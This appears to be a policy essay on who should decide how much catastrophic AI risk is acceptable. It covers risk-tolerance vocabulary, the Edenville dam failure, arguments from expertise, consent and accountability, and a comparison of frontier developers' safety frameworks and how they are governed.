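# Who Decides How Much Catastrophic AI Risk Is Acceptable: Developers, Regulators, Legislatures, Courts or the Public

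## What it means to set a risk tolerance, and the separate decisions involved

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Researchers, governments and the companies that build them worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure, or could escape human control and cause large-scale harm on its own. Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Nobody can rule out such an event, so a company that trains or releases a frontier model accepts some risk of it. Most of the people who would be harmed have no part in that decision.

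In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. For AI, developers still mostly make this decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

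Some people argue that companies should decide how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, while others favor regulatory agencies, legislatures, courts or the public. But "setting the risk tolerance" covers several tasks, and different bodies can do them.

### The vocabulary

*Risk* is the chance that something adverse will happen, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines it in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the general public. HSE adds that anyone estimating a risk must specify the event, its probability and the severity of its consequences. Lightning, for example, kills about one person in ten million in Britain each year.

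A *risk tolerance* is the greatest risk a decision-maker will accept from an activity. It may be written as a number or a sentence. If it is unwritten, an observer has to infer it from what the decision-maker allows. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will use the system to acquire a biological weapon. The company's tolerance for this harm is at least that large, regardless of its published policies.

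In HSE's usage, tolerating a risk is weaker than finding it acceptable. People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will keep reducing it where possible. A risk is acceptable to them when they are content to take it more or less as it is. Writers on AI tend not to distinguish the two.

A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Under the FAA's threshold for aircraft, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

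A *capability threshold* is a limit defined by what a model can do, and reaching it triggers required safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI set its "High" cybersecurity threshold at a model that can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. This threshold includes no probability or number of victims. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

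A *safety framework* is a developer's published document that lists the capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises safeguards and security controls for models that reach "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical", the company promises to halt further development until those controls meet a set standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve such documents.

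Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, then model how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold. In practice, developers have mostly set capability thresholds without the risk threshold meant to justify them.

### Five decisions

Somebody has to settle each of the following before a risky activity has a working limit:

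1. Which harms count.
2. What level of them is too much.
3. Whether a particular system is below that level.
4. Who can stop it if it is not.
5. Who answers afterwards if it goes wrong.

The Edenville Dam in central Michigan shows how much these can differ. The dam, completed in 1925, failed on 19 May 2020. The flood overtopped a second dam downstream, and the authorities ordered around 10,000 residents to evacuate, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a legal news site.

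The federal regulator was most concerned that an extreme flood would raise the reservoir dangerously high, so the argument over the dam was largely about the size of its spillway. The dam collapsed in a related but different way, when a section of the embankment suddenly lost its strength. The Independent Forensic Team concluded in *Failure of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (2022) that a spillway able to pass an extreme flood would almost certainly have prevented the failure by limiting the rise of the lake. The embankment would still have been vulnerable in later extreme floods, so a rule about spillway size only partly addressed this second pathway to harm.

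Two public bodies set different risk tolerances for the same dam and the same people living below it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required the dam to handle the "probable maximum flood", which CBS News describes as the product of the most severe combination of weather and water conditions reasonably possible in the area. Michigan required capacity for the flood that half the maximum rainfall would produce. The case study *Edenville Dam (Michigan, 2020)* calls the difference stark.

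Whether the dam met either standard was a separate question. FERC put the spillway's capacity at about half the probable maximum flood. According to the Mackinac Center, a think tank critical of the state's conduct, the state's first inspection found no deficiencies that would be expected to cause immediate failure, and officials explained after the collapse that they had been waiting for an assessment of the spillway. The owner, Boyce Hydro, argued in 2018 that the odds of a probable maximum flood in the next five to ten years were five to ten in a million, the trade magazine ENR reported. Even if that estimate was right, it did not show whether the dam was safe, because floods well short of the maximum would also have overwhelmed a spillway of half the required size.

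In 2018 FERC used its strongest power and revoked Boyce Hydro's licence. This ended licensed power generation but left the lake in place. As Landers (2022) recounts, authority over the dam then reverted to the state, so FERC's stricter standard no longer applied. Boyce Hydro had warned that revocation would also eliminate the only revenue for repairs, although the forensic team found that the company's projects did not earn enough anyway to support a full upgrade, which ENR reported would cost $5 million to $10 million.

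Afterwards, the owner said it could not have afforded the work, the state pointed to the unfinished assessment, and FERC hired the forensic team. A forensic investigation can establish causes, but a different kind of body has to decide who should pay or who should lose the power to make such decisions again.

These decisions can be divided the same way for AI. SB 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risk in the statute, requires each large developer to write its own framework, and provides for fines if the developer violates it. The legislature made the first decision and some of the fifth, and left most of the second and third to the company.

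### Stated and implied tolerance

Between 2018 and 2020, the people living below the Edenville dam faced a level of risk that nobody had exactly chosen. Michigan had a rule but had not yet established whether the dam complied, and the water stayed at the same level in the meantime. The *de facto tolerance* is the level of risk people actually run, whatever any institution has declared acceptable.

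Much of AI governance leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) identifies a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is "judged acceptable" but does not define acceptable.

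A public body can have decent reasons for not setting a risk tolerance. NIST notes that the right level depends heavily on the context and the use. But if the body doesn't choose a level, developers still release models that each carry some chance of serious harm, and the body permits the combined risk. Only a prohibition would bring that risk near zero, and a prohibition is also a choice of level, one that gives up the models' benefits.

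When assigning blame, it seems right to say that people do not tolerate a risk they have never considered or have no power to prevent. An agency with no authority over a model, for example, has not accepted anything. But the people exposed run the same risk either way. The question also becomes whether the legislature accepted the risk, since it could have given the agency authority and did not.

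One passage in NIST's framework looks like a limit. Where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the risks can be sufficiently managed. But the framework gives no probability above which a risk counts as "present". If any non-zero chance of catastrophe counts, every model with such a chance would have to wait. Otherwise, the developer still decides how large a risk must be to count.

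Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for a company to write down its risk tolerance, even if the risk itself stays the same. A company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then have great difficulty scrutinising it. A written level also makes it visible when a company later relaxes its standards. None of the twelve frameworks they studied stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, or documented a process for arriving at one. OpenAI came closer than most by roughly quantifying severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This defines which harms count, but not what probability of them is acceptable. The study graded documents, so a company could have a clearer limit in private, but outsiders could not scrutinise it.

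### Estimating a risk and accepting it

How likely a harm is, and how bad it would be, are questions of fact, even where the facts are hard to come by. Whether to put up with it is a value judgement. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the factual part, for one type of attack, as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the expected harm from each success. The risk a model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, summed over the types of attack. Take some invented numbers. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. A model that lifts the success rate to 1.5 in a hundred adds $50 million a year.

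Whether $50 million is too much depends on three trade-offs identified by Koessler and colleagues, which the arithmetic cannot settle: how to weigh the harm against the model's benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, treats choosing an acceptable failure rate as a separate public step that engineers cannot complete, and reports that no major jurisdiction has taken that step.

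Risk tolerances in older industries suggest how widely the value judgement can vary. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of that spread reflects different activities, since the survey compared the transport of dangerous substances in Britain with fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, but a 100,000-fold difference is hard to attribute to engineering alone.

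Estimates of frontier AI risk are poor, which undermines the natural arrangement, in which specialists estimate the risk and somebody with a mandate decides how much to accept. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimators rely on modelling and expert opinion. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Even for cybercrime, where losses occur every day, Anterola and colleagues start from a worldwide figure of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical limit.

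Suppose the limit is one in a thousand per year and the estimated risk ranges from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. The system passes only at the lower end of that range. Whoever chooses which figure to compare with the limit therefore decides whether the risk is acceptable, quite possibly in a technical appendix. Setting a safety margin in advance would make that choice visible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

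Values also enter earlier, when someone decides what the risk estimate will cover. Koessler and colleagues observe that a threshold covering only harm within twelve months would exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline, because many developers look at *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these baselines include human performance, the company's previous model, competitors' models and earlier states of the world. A model that seems to add almost no risk compared with a competitor's model from last month can seem alarming compared with a world that has neither model. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and uncertainty gives it room to do so.

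Developers mostly avoid estimating risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues report that acceptance criteria for frontier AI are usually capability thresholds, which use test results as a proxy for likelihood and severity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends this on behalf of the industry as a workable compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risks and closer to the harm than the amount of computing power used in training. That is a fair point about measurement, but Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect the outside conditions that make it more or less likely. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards. Developers' frameworks also tend to assess each risk separately. There is no agreed way to combine the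 risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control into a verdict on the whole model, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk is enough to rule it out.

The thresholds do not match across companies either. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues show that the same model can therefore be above OpenAI's "High" threshold and below Google DeepMind's. Each threshold combines a belief about how much harm a capability would cause with a view about how much harm is too much, and the published wording does not separate the two. If a threshold proves too lax, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer misjudged the risk or was willing to accept it.

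## Expertise, consent and accountability: the arguments over who should decide

A developer, an agency and an electorate could set different limits from the same estimate of danger. Before AI, lawyers, philosophers and engineers argued about who has the right to set the limit for toxic waste and nuclear power. Their main arguments concern who knows most about the danger, who bears it, and who has to answer for the choice.

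### Expertise

The case for leaving the level to experts runs roughly as follows:

1. A good limit depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what it would cost to reduce.
2. Specialists know these things better than the public or its representatives do.
3. Politicians who set limits in response to public fear spend heavily on small dangers and neglect large ones, which costs lives.
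4. So specialists should set the limit, at some distance from politics.

Stephen Breyer, a US judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, defended this view in his book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Zubler (1994), in a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, recounts his evidence. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million was spent to raise the number of days a year that a child could safely eat the dirt from 70 to 245, although the site was a swamp where no child was likely to eat any. A sewage rule meant to save one life every five years would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year by encouraging incineration. An aviation rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while an Environmental Protection Agency rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion for each death averted. At the aviation rule's cost per life, $4.2 billion would save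 42,000 people, so even someone who puts a very high value on life should want the money spent that way, if that many lives can still be saved at that cost.

Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which the public misjudges risks and Congress reacts with strict but uneven laws. Because the science is uncertain, the agencies' decisions look arbitrary, so the public trusts them less and demands more. To break the circle, he wanted a small group of career civil servants, with experience in several agencies and some insulation from politics, to set priorities across the government. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly recommended delegating such decisions to insulated experts who weigh costs against benefits.

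Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people's fears follow their cultural worldviews, including their idea of a good society, so a fear that Sunstein treats as an error may express a value, and an expert who corrects for the fear disregards that value too. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that this cultural influence is itself a product of bounded rationality, the mental limits that lead people to fear small dangers and ignore serious ones. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, held that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular perceptions for that reason, and added that worldviews influence expert assessments too.

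Sunstein seems right that the size of a danger doesn't depend on people's values. Radon in a basement causes the same number of cancers whatever the householder thinks of industry. But measurement can't tell us how much danger is worth accepting for cheaper electricity or a better AI model, and on that question Kahan and his co-authors have the stronger case. They do concede that the cost-benefit analysis favored by Sunstein's experts may spare the law a divisive and illiberal fight over whose culture it endorses. The method is also shaky for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to price.

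In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that experts' estimates already rest on value judgements. She also argued that it is rational for ordinary people to object to a small risk because nobody asked them or because others get the benefits.

The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, proposed a compromise in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It told agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a risk distinct from the choice of what to do about it, but advised against giving the two tasks to separate organisations. It also acknowledged that assessors have to make judgement calls where the evidence is incomplete, such as when they use the effects of high doses on animals to estimate the effects of low doses on people. Its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, partly rejoined the two tasks. The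 report recommended that analysis and public deliberation inform each other throughout, and that affected people take part from the start, when the questions for analysts are chosen. That advice fits frontier AI well because the results of a risk assessment depend heavily on the choice of baseline and time horizon.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take a stricter view. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of quantitative risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. He regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society. Yet he himself recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought equivalent to the routine risks people normally accept. This was only advice, but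 an engineer makes much of the decision by proposing a number to people who cannot check it.

Breyer's experts were civil servants with no product to sell, whereas the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that wants to release it. His best examples also concern dangers with enough data for experts to show that the public has ranked them wrongly. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the specialists' advantage is probably smaller and certainly harder to verify. All this supports giving a public agency a strong technical staff much more than it supports letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

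### Consent

According to the argument from consent, nobody may expose another person to a serious risk without that person's agreement, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the surgeon is right about the operation. Releasing a frontier model exposes many people who have not agreed, so on this view the decision belongs to them, however much the developer or the regulator knows. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the affected individuals among the established criteria for accepting a risk, alongside numerical limits and the use of the best available technology.

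Taken literally, the argument gives each person a veto. Suppose that only one person in a million would refuse a given risk, and that people make up their minds independently. The chance that a country of ten million agrees unanimously is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^{7}} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 22,000. A universal veto is therefore a ban in practice, and it would ban far more than AI, since trucks and chemical plants also endanger people who never agreed to them. It would let holdouts sell their signatures. It would also impose losses of its own: a patient who misses out on a drug that the model would have helped to find bears the cost of a stranger's refusal, and nobody asked the patient either.

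Defenders of consent can fall back on what people *would* agree to. In Zubler's economic version, regulators try to copy the bargain that the public and a polluter would strike if everybody had perfect information and bargaining cost nothing. People do accept small risks of death for money or convenience, as when they drive a little too fast to arrive on time, but they want more in return as the risk grows, and no sum is enough when death is nearly certain. This approach works tolerably for a factory that slightly raises the local cancer rate, but badly for a catastrophe, which may leave no solvent company to pay compensation and few survivors to receive it. Somebody must also work out what the hypothetical bargain would be, so the question of who decides remains.

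Voting is the practical substitute for unanimity. The majority at least runs the risk it chooses when everyone shares a danger evenly, but when the danger is concentrated, it can vote itself the benefits and leave the risk to others. In a country of ten million voters, for example, 60% might live well away from a proposed plant and each gain $500 a year from it, while the other 40% would each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death every year. The majority approves the plant, which kills about 4,000 people a year. Real cases are less stark, but the people living below the Edenville dam were also a small minority of Michigan's voters.

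Regulators partly answer this by limiting the risk to any one person, however large the total benefit. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set one threshold for an individual's risk of death and another for societal risk, meaning accidents that kill a group. They also report that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds around schools, hospitals and prisons. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr argued that democracies use both measures, while autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal one in order to preserve the regime.

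An individual limit gives a minority much of the protection that a veto was supposed to provide, without stopping everything. It does less for frontier AI, because a cyberattack or an epidemic could strike anywhere, whereas a nuclear regulator can count the people living within a mile of a plant. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI threshold may have to cover harm in every country. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, add that infrastructure damage that a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic in a poorer one. More than nine in ten of the world's people live outside the United States, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short of consent from everyone at risk. Within a single country, Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that official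 definitions of risk tend to reflect dominant views about whose interests matter and to leave out marginalised groups.

Consent, then, does not settle who should decide, but whoever does should tell people about the risk and hear their views before setting the limit. They should also not overlook heavy losses to a few people because the overall balance is favourable.

### Accountability

The argument from accountability is that whoever sets a risk tolerance chooses for other people and should therefore answer to them. Those people or their representatives should be able to question the decider, overrule the decision and remove the person who made it. Elected bodies come closest to meeting this standard. A legislator who accepts too much risk on the public's behalf can expect hostile questions, a vote to reverse the decision and eventually an election. An agency meets the standard indirectly,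 because the legislature can rewrite its mandate. A company executive answers mainly to a board and shareholders, who may have profited from the risk.

The argument from accountability does not require the decider to know more than anyone else, as the argument from expertise does, and it does not need unanimity. But voters can remove a government that allowed a catastrophe only after it has happened, so the power to question the decider beforehand matters most. That power depends on the decider having written down a limit and some reasons for it. Stelling and colleagues scored one developer zero on consulting the public or seeking regulators' guidance on acceptable risk, because they found no evidence that it had done either.

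In the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone identified a different problem, which is that elected bodies cannot commit themselves over time. No legislature can bind the next one, and politicians facing an election give little weight to what happens long after it. Suppose a parliament caps the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000. Two years later a company has a model that exceeds the cap but is expected to create thousands of jobs, and the majority then in power prefers a cap of one in 10,000. Companies can anticipate this change and spend less on meeting the original cap, so the cap is weak from the day it passes, even if everyone who voted for it was sincere. Majone's remedy was an independent agency whose officials do not depend on the next election, as many governments had already adopted for monetary policy.

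Elected bodies can also fail to keep a limit steady by tightening it too far. In Breyer's account, Congress overreacted to one scare after another and produced a jumble of limits that nobody would have chosen as a whole.

Independence may remove the accountability that made public bodies attractive. Senator Joseph Biden made this sort of complaint at Breyer's confirmation hearing, calling him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer's book had already argued that a single group with published criteria would turn many scattered decisions into a few policy choices that Congress and the public could follow. Majone likewise thought that clear statutory goals, a duty to give reasons and review by courts could keep an independent agency accountable.

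Majone thought independent agencies suited problems of efficiency, where a good policy can leave nearly everybody better off, but that elected politicians should make decisions that take from some people to benefit others. A limit on catastrophic AI risk involves both. Nearly everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, but the profits from taking the risk go to a few companies, while the danger extends to people who may never use their products. By Majone's reasoning, a legislature should set at least the broad level of acceptable risk, and an agency can then apply it and defend it against short-term pressure.

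The comparison with central banks also makes an independent AI agency look easier to hold to account than it would be. Inflation figures come out every month, so outsiders soon notice when a bank misses its target. Suppose an AI agency has a mandate to hold the yearly risk of catastrophe to one in 100,000 but allows one in a thousand. There would still be about a 95% chance of fifty years without a catastrophe, so nobody could detect the failure from the outcome. Officials who are protected from voters may also still come to favour the industry they regulate. Independence makes a limit last longer, but outsiders need other ways to check that the agency is enforcing it, such as testing estimates that the agency publishes.

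### What researchers on AI thresholds prefer

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues applied the argument from accountability to risk thresholds. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define these thresholds, with better incentives than companies, particularly where a company's activities put outsiders at risk. But companies were already making release decisions, so their position is "ideally regulators, but at least companies". They ask companies to start experimenting with thresholds at once and regulators to explore the area. Over time, they want thresholds set by regulators to inform development and release decisions directly.

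Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed a wider group in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts: 268 from a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 other AI researchers. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part (43.8%). The questionnaire had 98 optional statements, each rated from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 people answered the items on who should set thresholds, which covered thresholds for capability and computing power as well as risk.

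| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The two options that put companies in sole charge got the lowest ratings of all 98 statements, probably because respondents were concerned about conflicts of interest. The statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey, and the concern that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold scored 1.44.

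The rating of -1.03 does not necessarily count against the proposal from Koessler and colleagues, which also starts with companies and moves to regulators. Respondents were rating an arrangement in which companies decide *alone* in the meantime. Someone could reject that and still think a company with a written threshold is better than one without. The survey did not include that comparison.

The support for panels should also be read with caution, because the survey item did not specify who would prevail if company and government members disagreed. Respondents were indifferent to a more definite item on shared decision-making, in which governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them. They may have wanted civil society and affected people to be involved, or they may have found a panel easier to support because its voting rules were unspecified. When asked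 who should give input, the respondents, themselves experts, rated academic and research institutions highest, at 1.43, compared with 1.04 for affected people and 0.66 for the general public. They did not want to leave the public out, but some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Citizens' assemblies are one response to that doubt, since they give ordinary people time and evidence before asking for their views.

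Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small, and they reported only descriptive statistics and some comparisons between sectors. Respondents may have understood the key terms differently, and a long questionnaire about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The paper's flow chart also shows 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171, not 166. These problems are unlikely to reverse a rating as low as -1.43, but the difference between -0.42 and -0.03 should not be given much weight. An accompanying public consultation drew only 45 participants, of whom 12 stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. The survey is also not fully independent of the earlier proposal, since Jonas Schuett worked on both.

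Later writers are less willing to let companies go first. Raman and colleagues argue that industry cannot set tolerances alone, because risk appetites differ so much between sectors, institutions and countries. They cite another expert survey in which between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West, writing mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, go further and accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of already taking over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They point out that elected representatives, regulators and expert bodies together set most US safety thresholds in the past. That history supports a public role, but experts also did much of the work.

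*Bounding the Black Box* has a similar tension, because it proposes public deliberation on failure rates but models it on the expert consensus that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. Standards bodies would then turn the agreed rates into technical rules. The paper recognises that many uses of AI have no accident record and no settled public view to write down, which was less of a problem for aviation. The process therefore has to create agreement as well as record it.

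Ziosi and colleagues still treat acceptance criteria as an open problem in 2026. They name developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public to work on how to tie those criteria to actual harms. Their list does not include regulators, whom Koessler and colleagues consider the most legitimate choice.

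## Developers setting their own thresholds

The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed gave their lowest ratings to AI companies setting thresholds alone, but that is roughly how it works today. A company's own staff decide which capabilities are dangerous, test its models for those capabilities, interpret the results and choose whether to release the models.

### How a company approves a model

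Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published an unusually full account of its procedure. The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, is a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The steps are:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess its models and draft the report. For each way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, they analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. They also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.
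2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. Anthropic usually asks outside experts it trusts to do the same.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board.
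5. Anthropic publishes the report, with some redactions.

In an ordinary case, two Anthropic employees make the final decision, and the board hears about it afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

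Most of the policy's standards are set in words rather than numbers. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model, but Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly". The threshold for automated AI research does include numbers, but they measure capability rather than danger. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer therefore judge anew for every report how much risk is too much.

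Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The trust must approve the reviewer and can request a review at other times. Reviewers see an almost unredacted report and can publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release. They have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the release decision. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Employees may be a stronger check in practice, since at least 200 of them receive the full report and staff can report violations anonymously.

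The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Before the February rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI, a research organisation, traces this promise in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* to the first version, in which Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce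 what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The rewrite added the Risk Reports but removed the simplest promise that outsiders could hold the company to.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirms that the leadership makes the final decisions.

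OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. A security incident that summer also contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

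On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could, without human direction, find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. OpenAI released it the same month. The delays were expensive, but OpenAI itself identified the danger, decided which safeguards it required and judged them good enough, all in less than two months.

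It is disputed even who assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

OpenAI has also loosened its rule before. It had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it decided to consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Seventeen months later it released a model at the level above "high". Some of the change may be relabelling, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do. But a reader of the original promise would hardly have expected this outcome. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,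 a critical commentary on the 2025 version, called the new structure more sensible but doubted that it was much of a commitment, since it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again.

### How the frameworks compare

Companies do not agree on which harms count as catastrophic. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document of this kind, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold in that framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. An attack that killed 60 people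 would exceed that threshold but would probably be far less severe than the harms described in Anthropic's policy.

Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only one of twelve developers to address all four areas of danger they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But its framework relies more than the others on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which makes it hard to predict what the company would do.

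xAI, which develops the Grok models, has committed itself to less. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why the thresholds disappeared. Whatever the reason, nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

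A December 2025 study scored each developer's framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which came from an earlier proposal for adapting risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

| Framework | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
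| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The governance column is the most relevant to who decides, since it covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and what the company tells outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often did not specify who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

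At least one developer scored zero on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance more broadly.

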